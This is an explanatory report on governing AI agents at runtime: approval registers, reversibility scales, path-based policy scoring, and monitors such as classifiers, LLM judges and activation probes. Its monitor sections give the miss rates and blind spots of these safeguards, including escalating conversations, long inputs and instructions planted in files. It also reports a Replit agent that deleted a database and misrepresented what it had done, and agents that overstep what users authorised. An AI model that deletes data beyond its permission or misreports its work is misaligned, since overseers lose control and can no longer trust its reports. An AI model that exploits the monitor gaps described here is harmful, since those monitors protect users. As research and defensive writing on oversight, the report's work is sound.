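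Agencies have added their own procedures. FedScoop reports that the Labor Department uses an impact assessment form and continually reviews the completed forms, while the Energy Department has a working group on high-impact AI.

### What audits and registers reveal

In September 2026, a review by the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and that its AI governance board had not met, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's register also omitted a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans.

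The agency's managers told the inspector general that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list supports that view because it includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. However, the presumption of high impact applies only if the output is a principal basis for a decision. The agency accepted all six of the review's recommendations. If managers and auditors can't agree on the tier of a tool with one fairly clear purpose, they are unlikely to agree on the tier of a general agent halfway through a task.

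Other agencies struggled to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline for applying OMB's requirements to high-impact uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, but some did not respond. The table gives four examples from the article.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others to pre-deployment or retired them |
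| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, while its register listed the independent review as unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact |
| Energy | Changed Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, at one laboratory, from high-impact to not high-impact |

The Energy Department's change is the most relevant to general-purpose agents, because Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant and Copilot Studio is a tool for building such assistants. One label for the whole product will be wrong for some sessions, though the new label may well be right for most of what the laboratory's staff do. A "high-impact" label requires all the heavy safeguards even for drafting meeting notes, and a "not high-impact" label may leave the ranking of job applicants without any of them. OMB's rules would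 allow the department to list the product's uses separately, which would be more accurate but would mean more entries to review. The department didn't respond to questions about its reasons for the change.

These cases don't show how well private companies do. Federal agencies had a written test, a deadline and outside auditors, but many companies have none of these.

### Why reviewing every use doesn't scale

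A company could try to close the gap by approving each new use separately. If 2,000 employees each found five new kinds of task for the agent every month, and each review took an hour, the company would need 10,000 hours of review a month, or about 63 full-time reviewers. In practice, staff would wait, give up or go ahead without approval.

The company could instead require the agent to list its intended steps before starting, and have the manager or a reviewer accept or reject the list. If the manager wrote "deal with the applications" and the agent planned to rank the applicants and email the rejections, the person checking the plan would see the problem before any rejections were sent.

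Approving plans works less well when the user changes the subject one instruction at a time, because each short plan can look harmless. The reviewer would need to see earlier plans from the same session. A plan can also become out of date when the agent opens a CV containing hidden instructions, so the software would have to stop the agent whenever its steps departed from the plan. Approval adds very little if the manager who wants the ranking also approves the plan.

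A company could also treat the agent like an apprentice, who starts with simple work under close supervision and gets more freedom after doing it well. The company might have someone check every file the agent edits in its first month, then one in ten, and only later let it send routine emails unchecked. This puts most of the reviewing at the start, when the company knows least about the agent.

A good record in one kind of work is poor evidence of how an agent will perform in another. An agent that has corrected 5,000 dates without a mistake may still judge job applicants unfairly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that errors in software surface quickly, whereas checking legal work requires a qualified practitioner. Mistakes in hiring are even harder to detect. A company rarely learns that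 someone it rejected would have been good at the job, so an agent could appear to have a perfect record simply because nobody can see its mistakes.

A company that uses this method should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of task and start new records when the supplier replaces the model. It should also decide deliberately when to relax supervision. As users of Claude Code gain experience, they more often let it act without approving each step, whether or not anyone has checked that the extra trust is justified.

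### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and it focuses on what an agent can do.

The framework has four parts. Companies should assess the risks beforehand and limit them, for example by restricting an agent's tools, data and autonomy. They should make particular people accountable and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. They should test agents, introduce them gradually and monitor them in use. They should give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

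Limits on tools and data are more practical than an approved purpose because they still apply when the subject changes. An agent that can't send email outside the company can't email a rejection to an applicant, whatever the manager types. The supermarket would find this limit easier to enforce than a rule against "employment decisions". But limiting actions does less to prevent harm from the agent's output. The manager could copy the agent's ranking into an ordinary email, and the chatbot in the homework session needs no tools to give dangerous advice.

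The limits may also need to change when an agent starts dealing with agents outside the company. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those that several organisations share, and open environments with no central authority. Controls that are enough for the first kind aren't enough for the other two, because the company can't inspect or stop every agent involved. An approval for an internal agent should therefore lapse if somebody connects that agent to a supplier's agent.

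### A specimen approval entry

The entry below is for the supermarket chain's use of the office agent. It assumes that the supplier has excluded hiring and the other Annex III uses in all its documents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and owner | Office agent, current model version. The head of administration is responsible for it |
| Approved uses | Formatting files, drafting and summarising documents, scheduling meetings, suggesting travel |
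| Prohibited uses | Scoring, ranking, filtering or recommending people for jobs, shifts, promotion or dismissal, and all other Annex III uses |
| Risk tier | Not high-risk. The file contains dated copies of the supplier's exclusions |
| Permitted data | Shared office files. Job applications for formatting and interview scheduling only. No personnel, health or payroll records |
| Permitted tools | Reading and editing files, calendars, email. No payments and no connection to outside agents |
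| Actions that need approval | Any email to someone outside the company, any permanent deletion, any removal of a person from a list. The approver must see the session's earlier instructions |
| Records | Instructions, tool calls, changed files and approvals, for 12 months, subject to data-protection rules |
| Reasons to pause a session | An instruction to compare or judge people, an attempt to open prohibited data, a step outside the approved uses |
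| Reasons for a new review | A new tool or data source, a new model, a change in the supplier's description, a saved prompt that affects individuals, or a second prohibited request from the same department |
| Expiry | Six months after approval, unless the owner renews it |

The 12-month period would let the supermarket compare a first ranking in March with a common practice in October. Saved prompts are a trigger because a template is good evidence that a department has adopted a new use. A second prohibited request leads to a review because the staff may have a legitimate need that the company should meet with a proper recruitment tool.

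The supermarket can use the agent's settings to enforce the limits on payments, personnel records and outside email. It can't use them to enforce the ban on judging people, because the agent uses the same tool to correct a date and to enter a candidate's score. A person or a program has to read the instruction and the changed file during the session and recognise what they mean for the applicant.

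## Defining stakes so that software can track them

A program can detect high stakes only after someone defines them as facts it can record at each step. Five facts cover most cases: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, whom it would affect, which area of law applies, and how far the output determines what happens. The table lists these facts for three moments in the two example sessions.

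| | Ranking the applicants | Emailing the rejections | The student's message about not wanting to be alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A lost chance of a job | A lost chance of a job | Possibly a death |
| Reversibility | The manager can discard the ranking | The applicants have read the email | Possibly none |
| People affected | Forty applicants outside the conversation | The same forty | The user |
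| Legal domain | Employment, listed in Annex III | Employment | Nothing in Annex III |
| How far the output decides | Depends on how the manager uses it | The email carries out the decision | The reply may influence the student |

### Severity and reversibility

The kind of harm and the amount of harm are separate facts. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) points out in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* that a privacy harm can be a draft that the user can still discard or a document that an outsider has already received. The paper's scale grades what an agent did from 0 to 6. A reversible action that affects only the user scores 2, and an irreversible one scores 3. An action that reaches another person scores 4, and one that gives somebody new access scores 5. A chain of increasingly harmful actions scores 6.

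The scale suits its purpose of grading attacks on office agents, but a single ranking produces odd results in other settings. An unwanted calendar invitation to a colleague ranks above the permanent loss of the user's only copy of a file, and harm to the student alone could never score above 3. It is safer to store the five facts separately and combine only the ones each rule needs.

Reversibility is harder to record than it looks, because an undo command doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo the harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes.

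| Class | Meaning | Example from the office session |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading the spreadsheet |
| R1 | Restorable | Correcting dates, with the old version saved |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Booking an interview room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Changing who can open the personnel folder |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing a rejection |

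An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has saved the earlier state in full, the user has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A rejection email fails the last condition once the applicant has read it, even if the company deletes its own copy.

Restoring the earlier state can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit test files, then simulated a colleague changing a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work every time, while a method that merged the two versions removed only the agent's edit. If the manager adds interview notes after the agent corrects the dates, the correction becomes harder to undo.

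People also disagree about these classes. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 software tools that the project had already classified, only 75 ratings matched the project's. Most of the others were higher, partly because Sufi and the project made different assumptions about who might see a change. A company that adopts such a scale should write down its assumptions beside each rating.

### How far the output decides

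*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions in twelve classes. It puts recommending in the fourth class and labels it "fully reversible", while it puts moving funds in the ninth and treats it as irreversible. The "fully reversible" label is reasonable for the recommendation alone, since anyone can delete a list. But if the manager accepts a ranking without reading the applications, the ranking determines forty outcomes before the agent sends anything.

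The federal and Colorado tests depend on this fact, which is the hardest of the five to record because it concerns what a person does after the agent finishes a step.

### Why the subject isn't enough

A message's topic is an unreliable measure of stakes, even though it is the easiest thing to detect. A student writing an essay on suicide in nineteenth-century novels may use the word thirty times and be in no danger, while a student who is in danger may never use it. In an office, the question "What makes a hiring process fair?" is about recruitment but affects nobody, whereas the instruction "move everyone with two marks to the second sheet" may end someone's chance of a job without mentioning recruitment.

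Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, distinguish the harmfulness of a text from the risk to its author. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist sorted them into four risk levels. The lowest level covers general references and concern for someone else. The second covers passive thoughts of not wanting to exist, the third covers active thoughts with signs such as researching a method, and the highest covers an attempt or immediate danger. Each level calls for a different response, from making resources available to emergency care.

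OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for harmful content, separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well. It scored 0.86 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It scored only 0.395 when sorting posts into all four levels, because it put too many in the most severe one. Language models scored 0.562 on the four-level task when their instructions included the psychiatrist's definitions of the levels.

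Every post came from a crisis forum, so the study can't show how often such a tool would mistake a literature essay for an emergency. It does show that a careful written description of what separates one level from the next improved results without a better detector. Any company could commission such a description.

### From domain to single action

Nannini and colleagues propose a four-level hierarchy in which each level inherits the properties of the one above, so that every possible action doesn't have to be rated from scratch. The top level is the domain, such as human resources. A domain contains processes, such as filling a vacancy. A process contains types of decision, such as choosing whom to reject, and each type covers particular actions at runtime, such as writing scores beside forty names.

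When the agent proposes to write those scores, the software finds the action's place in the hierarchy and looks up what it inherits. The domain supplies the data-protection rules on staff and applicants. The process adds the Annex III entry on recruitment and lists the applicants as the people affected, and the type of decision adds a risk profile. A company can override any of this at a lower level, for example by marking interview scheduling as less serious than the rest of recruitment.

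The software then adds information about the specific case, including how confident the model is, whether the data differ from the model's usual inputs, and who is affected. The same type of decision can therefore need different oversight in different cases. For example, ranking forty invented applicants in a training exercise has the same place in the hierarchy as ranking forty real ones, but it doesn't affect anyone's chances of getting a job.

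This gives each action its own profile but doesn't change the product's legal tier. The weak point is placing each action correctly. If the software files scoring a candidate under clerical work, the action inherits the wrong properties at every level below.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Even a correct profile describes one action at a time, but many rules are about the order of actions. *Concordat* (2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that must describe a booking change and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. A fixed permission can allow or forbid booking changes, but it can't allow them only after the customer says "yes".

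*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent needs permission to read the transactions and to send money, but a list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anybody. Nobody can write the correct recipient into the permission beforehand, because the agent learns who it is only by reading the transactions. The rule has to refer to the result of that earlier step.

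Their system, Sapien, turns the user's request into such a rule before the agent starts work. Even assuming an attacker fully controlled the agent, Sapien's rules excluded 93–95% of attacks in one benchmark and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. On the longer tasks, a list of permitted tools excluded about half as many.

Sapien would help when hidden text in a CV redirects the office agent to send forty emails, because the manager never asked for them. It would do little when the manager asks for a ranking, because its rules come from the request, and by design it doesn't check whether the request is acceptable. A company also needs rules from its approval register or the law that apply even when the user wants something else.

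### Policies on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) offers a general way to write both kinds of rule. It starts with the execution path so far, P, in which each step is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a task handed to another agent.

Before the agent takes its next step, software checks the proposed action against every policy. A policy is a function with four inputs:

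π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, including its registered purpose, owner and risk class. P is the path so far, and s is the proposed action, including its input but not its output, which doesn't exist yet. Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy.

The shared record matters when a company divides the work between agents. If one agent ranks the applicants and another sends the emails, the second agent's path contains only emails, but Σ can record that the names came from a ranking.

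In this scheme, a fixed permission is a policy that ignores most of its inputs and returns 0 or 1 based only on the agent's identity and the type of action proposed. A written instruction to the model, such as "never rank applicants", isn't a policy, because it makes the forbidden action less likely without checking whether the agent is about to take it.

Kaptein and colleagues also require policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can reproduce a decision. Language models aren't reliably deterministic, so if a company uses one to judge an action, the framework records the model's answer as a step on the path, and the policy reads that answer.

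The software combines the separate scores into one:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ stands for the product of the bracketed terms, one for each policy. Each term is the chance that the action complies with that policy, so the product is the chance that it complies with all of them. One minus the product is the chance that it breaks at least one.

### A running state instead of the full history

A path can contain thousands of steps, and rereading all of them before each new one would be slow. Most policies need only a few facts about the past, so the software can keep a small running state, such as the most sensitive data the agent has opened, whether a person has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. It updates these values after each step. For all the example policies in the paper, this gives the same result as reading the whole path.

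But the state contains only what somebody decided to save. In the version of the office session where harmless steps add up, a state with a sensitivity level and a step count doesn't record the marks beside applicants' names. The company would have to add an entry such as "this sheet contains marks against named people", and to do that it would have to foresee that the marks could be used to filter applicants.

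The log must also record the facts that the rules refer to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied rules such as "no deletion without earlier approval" to recorded sessions from a public benchmark. The rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless sessions (29.3%). The recordings contained no approvals, so every deletion or payment looked unapproved, and rules meant to check a session's history in effect checked only the type of action.

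Waghmare and Sufi had better results with software that remembers whether the agent has read something. Once it has, the software treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. On recorded sessions, this rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular step, compared with 18 for a rule that looked only at whether an action read or wrote data. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule, although both ask about one and a half times per session. The improvement depended entirely on treating a visit to a web page as a way to send data out. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the rule stopped only 18 of the attacks.

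### The office session, step by step

Two of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe illustrate how the scores behave. The sensitivity policy applies when an action would send data outside the company. Its score is the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has opened, divided by the top level on the company's scale. The length policy's score rises steadily with each completed step and reaches 1 at a maximum number of steps.

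Suppose the supermarket rates data from 0 to 5 and gives job applications a 3. It counts only tool calls as steps and sets the maximum at 30. The agent sends all forty rejections in a single call.

| Proposed action | Sensitivity score | Length score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the applications | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the dates | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Write the ranking into the sheet | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
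| Email the rejections | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Save a copy of the sheet | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Opening the file sets the sensitivity level in the running state to 3. This has no effect until the agent proposes to send an email. The sensitivity policy then returns 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the length policy returns 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1. The chance of complying with both is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the combined score is 0.64. If the agent had emailed a supplier before opening the applications, the sensitivity policy would have returned 0 for the same tool.

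The ranking scores only 0.07, although that is where the session enters the higher risk tier. Neither policy concerns judging people. The supermarket could use its approval entry to add a third policy that returns 1 whenever an action would score, rank or filter named people. The ranking's combined score would then be 1, whatever the other policies returned, because one of the terms in the product would be zero.

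Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be yes-or-no rules like this one. For those, the formula only shows whether any rule has been triggered. The harder task, deciding whether an action falls under the rule, is left to the classifier.

### What the scores don't measure

Kaptein and colleagues present a concept and report no experiments. Kyvvu, the company where all three work, is developing software based on the concept, but they don't report how well it catches violations or how much useful work it stops. The example above shows that the arithmetic works, but it isn't evidence that 0.64 is the right number.

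There is good reason to doubt that the sensitivity score is a probability, because it is calculated as a ratio of two labels. If the supermarket switched to a ten-point scale and gave job applications a 5, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 without any change in the risk. The ratio also ignores what the email contains, so once the agent has opened the applications, even an email ordering sandwiches for the interview panel scores 0.6.

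If the scores were real probabilities, about 70% of the actions that score 0.7 would be violations. Checking this requires many sessions in which people have marked the violations, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't yet enough of this data. For now, Kyvvu's software treats its scores as indications of seriousness. Even a company that had the data would need to keep checking, because a detector calibrated on one set of conversations may not be calibrated for the ones it is used on (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*).

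Multiplying the scores also assumes that the policies fail independently. This hardly matters with two policies scored 0.6 and 0.1, which must combine to something between 0.6 and 0.7, but it matters much more as policies are added. Ten policies that each return 0.2 combine to 0.89. If a single mistake, such as attaching the wrong file, would break all ten at once, the true chance is only 0.2. A company that keeps adding overlapping rules could therefore block ordinary work that no single rule would block. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and recommend running new policies without enforcement first.

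Warning signs seem to occur together, at least in conversations. Akpinar and colleagues looked for eight worrying behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging the user's attachment, in chatbots' replies from 705 conversations with people who showed signs of delusion. When one of the seven behaviours common enough to measure was detected in a reply, other worrying behaviours were 3.6 to 15.3 times as likely in the same reply as their overall rates would suggest. This makes independence a poor default, though it doesn't test the formula directly, because the formula requires independence only after taking the path into account.

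A separate problem is that v measures the chance of breaking a rule, not how much harm would follow. Emailing forty rejections and emailing next week's rota to the wrong branch could both score 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues mention that a company could attach a cost to each violation. Tracking stakes requires such a cost, and the five facts at the start of this section could supply it.

### The last step and the worst step

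In this framework, a company manages risk across all its agents by adding up the scores at the final step of each task and keeping the expected total within a budget. The final step in the office session is saving a copy of the sheet, so the session would count as 0.13, even though the step before it, which sent rejections to forty people, had scored 0.64.

A score reflects the whole path only if the policy behind it is written to count past harm. Kaptein and colleagues argue that every score already reflects the path, because policies can take earlier steps into account. But their own sensitivity policy returns 0 for any action that doesn't send data out, whatever the agent sent before.

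Conversations can follow the same pattern. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated users with mental health problems and scored the chatbots' replies. Concerning behaviour increased on average as conversations went on, but in one group it rose and then declined. A score taken at the end would make those conversations look better than they were.

Owiredu-Ashley uses the worst step instead, which would give the office session 0.64. This is better for judging a session afterwards, but it scores one serious action the same as five. The scale's top level is meant to cover such chains of actions. When Owiredu-Ashley asked three language models to grade recorded sessions, they mostly agreed with the scale, but all three missed every chain, grading each by its worst single action. A company could keep both the worst score and a count of the people affected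 so far, which for the office session would be 0.64 and forty.

The size of a step affects the numbers too. If the agent sent the rejections one at a time, the length policy alone would reach 1 at the 28th email, although the 28th applicant is no worse off than the first. And if the agent wrote a short program that ranked the applicants and emailed them, the log might show only one step, "run program", and not the ranking or the emails.

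### Conversations without tool calls

In the homework session, every step on the path is a call to the language model, and the proposed action is the reply that the chatbot has drafted but not yet sent. The framework still works in principle, but the running state has to hold facts about what the student has written instead of about files and approvals.

While the student asks about quadratic equations, the state is empty. The software adds a note after the message about not sleeping. After the message about not wanting to be alive, it raises the severity to the second of the four levels that Krishnan and colleagues use, and it should keep that level when the student goes back to algebra. If the student then asks for help with a letter to a younger brother, the letter could be a goodbye, which belongs in the highest level. The software can distinguish this request from an ordinary writing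 task, which it would have been at the start of the session, only by using the saved state.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) describes a real case in which recognising risk required memory of earlier messages. A user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, explained a private code in which colours stood for levels of risk and symbols for self-harm. Later messages used only the code, and the safety classifier didn't react to them because nothing in their wording referred to self-harm. A running state would have had to include the key to the code as well as the severity level.

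OpenAI uses something similar in ChatGPT. A model trained for the purpose writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a saved note can affect every later reply that relies on it.

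Other researchers have tried to express the state as numbers. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) examines sessions that become dangerous even though every message scores low. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A weighted average of the three ranked a risky session above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One reason may be that a large change of subject can be harmless, as when the homework session moves from algebra to history. Training a model on the signals gave better results.

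To track the stakes, the software has to read the student's messages as well as the chatbot's replies. Akpinar and colleagues deliberately examine only the replies, which protects users' privacy and focuses on what the company can change. But if the chatbot answered the student perfectly, such a system would record nothing, however much danger the student was in.

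## Detecting a rise in stakes while the session runs

A running state helps only if something fills it in correctly. In the office session, a program has to recognise that the numbers going into a spreadsheet are scores for job applicants. In the homework session, it has to recognise that a sentence in the middle of the algebra is about suicide. It has to do this before the agent sends the emails or the chatbot replies.

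### Five methods compared

| Method | What it examines | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tools and data | The type of action, its destination and the files involved | Almost nothing | A new use of the same tool |
| Text classifier | The wording of a message or reply | Low | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| Second language model as judge | Whatever part of the session the company gives it | High, because each check is another model call | One action buried in a very long session |
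| Probe | The model's internal activity as it processes the text | Almost nothing for whoever runs the model | A serious passage inside a lot of harmless text |
| The agent's own report | Anything the agent has read or done | Low | Mistakes the agent hasn't noticed |

A rule that holds every outgoing email would catch the rejections in any language and however the manager worded the request, but not the ranking. Rules can also be badly designed. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, ran an agent on simulated workplace tasks and tried a rule that flagged a run whenever the agent used the network at all or ran code with sensitive data. It caught 44.7% of the runs that ended in a violation and flagged 55.9% of the harmless ones, which is worse than flagging runs at random.

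Text classifiers are small models trained to label text, for example as self-harm or violence. They work on conversations, but *StepGuard* (2026) found that they generally struggle with agents, especially when the correct label depends on tool use over several steps. Some classifiers built for agents were better at judging a finished run but no better at judging a single step, and one was worse at single steps than the general model it was built from. A live monitor has to judge the next step, so a classifier's good score on finished runs is weak evidence that it will work as one.

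A second language model is the most flexible option, because a company can ask it a specific question, such as whether the next action would rank or filter named people. Its accuracy still depends on the information it is given. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, a small model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of harmless runs. When it was also given the three previous actions, it caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of harmless runs.

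The agent could also report that its task has become serious. It has read more of the session than any outside monitor, but its report depends on the same judgement that may have gone wrong. The Replit agent that deleted a database, for example, also misrepresented what it had done. Stopping when an agent gives a warning is sensible, but an agent's assurance that everything is fine shouldn't override an alarm from another method.

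### Training a probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inside the model, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = σ( (1/S) Σ θ·a )

Here a is the list of activations for one token, θ is a list of weights, and S is the number of tokens. The function σ converts the average into a number between 0 and 1.

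To train a probe, researchers collect texts labelled high-stakes or low-stakes, run them through the language model, and save the activations from one layer. A program then adjusts the probe's weights in small steps until its scores are close to 1 for the high-stakes texts and close to 0 for the others. The language model doesn't change. Running the probe takes very little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations to write its answer.

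Averaging works badly in long sessions. Suppose ten tokens about suicide each score 8 and every other token scores −2. In a message of 20 tokens, the average is 3, which σ converts to 0.95. If the same ten tokens appear in a session of 1,000 tokens, the average is −1.9, which σ converts to 0.13. An attention probe reduces this problem by learning a second list of weights, which determines how much each token counts towards the average.

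Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. The supermarket could train a probe for an open-weight model on its own servers, but for an agent that it uses over the internet, it would depend on the supplier.

### The first study of probes for high stakes

In the main study of this method, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

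GPT-4o wrote the training examples, starting with pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low. In one pair, a teacher's class finds dead fish and illegal chemical waste on a beach, while another teacher's pupils lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that somebody in each situation might send, varying the language, length, tone and style. It also rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded anything rated from 4 to 7, which left about 8,000 examples. The researchers also removed many examples containing words that gave away the label, such as "minor", but a simple word-counting program could still label 88.9% of the training examples correctly.

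The tests used 6,461 examples from six outside datasets: chats with an assistant, tool-use conversations, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, social-media posts about mental health, and attempts to obtain harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again dropped ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of these models were prompted to judge the stakes, and some of the smaller ones were fine-tuned on the same examples as the probes.

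The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random high-stakes example scores above a random low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. The attention probe averaged 0.916. Llama models given written instructions scored 0.877 at 8 billion parameters and 0.929 at 70 billion, although another table in the paper gives 0.916 and 0.970 for the same models. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the probe by either figure, but it is unclear whether the 8-billion-parameter model did worse.

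The results look weaker when false alarms must be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes examples, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be the only monitor if false alarms directly affected users.

The probe's advantage is that it needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model and 140 billion for the 70-billion one.

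Probes trained only on messages invented by GPT-4o transferred fairly well to the outside data. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the largest language model. The method also worked on smaller models, scoring 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B. But on the mental-health posts, the probes did worse than almost every language model they were compared with, and the researchers don't know why, which is a reason not to rely on such a probe in the homework session.

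A single word could cause the probe to misclassify a message. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed "emergency". It also gave lower scores to a serious request that followed a harmless one, such as a request for ways to harass people on the streets after a request for a Barcelona trip plan. A session that changes use partway through has the same structure, but with a lot more harmless text before the change.

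### Later work on probes

Google DeepMind has used probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports how often different probe designs failed. Some of the test conversations began harmlessly or ambiguously and became explicitly malicious over several turns.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Escalating conversations missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed | Ordinary short requests flagged |
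|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.3% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

The chosen probe scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score, so harmless material elsewhere can't dilute it. This nearly solves the problem of length. Escalating conversations remain harder, presumably because no single window contains all the evidence. The probe's miss rate was about three times as high on these conversations as on short attacks, whereas the language model's miss rate rose much less. This is the closest published test of probes on sessions that change partway through, although it covers cyberattacks, a narrower target than stakes in general.

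In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used the medical notes in McKenzie and colleagues' data to test a monitor that combined a probe with word statistics. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% and 10%, it caught 64% and 74% of high-stakes notes. The thresholds were stricter than intended, with actual false-alarm rates of about 0.7% and 2.3%.

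In Gao's tests of agents that had read planted instructions, some thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced nearly twice as many on new tasks. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company would choose. Anyone buying a monitor should therefore ask how much it catches at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on sessions like their own.

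One argument for probes is that a model's internal activity might contain information that the text doesn't. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea with monitors that predicted whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model rereading an altered version of the transcript. The original activations improved the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. This suggests that, at least for behaviour that leaves traces in the text, the main advantage of probes is that they need little compute.

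### The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode

The most detailed error rates from a product in use are for auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. A language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges most other actions before they run.

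The classifier checks the agent's actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action at length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the contents of files and web pages. This keeps the agent's justifications and any planted instructions from influencing the classifier. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse at catching real cases.

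| | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented data-theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes further than the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when the user asked for a tidy-up. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real examples, and a standard calculation puts the true rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. An instruction to "deal with the applications" could easily lead to the same mistake.

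In newer tests reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Separately, Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

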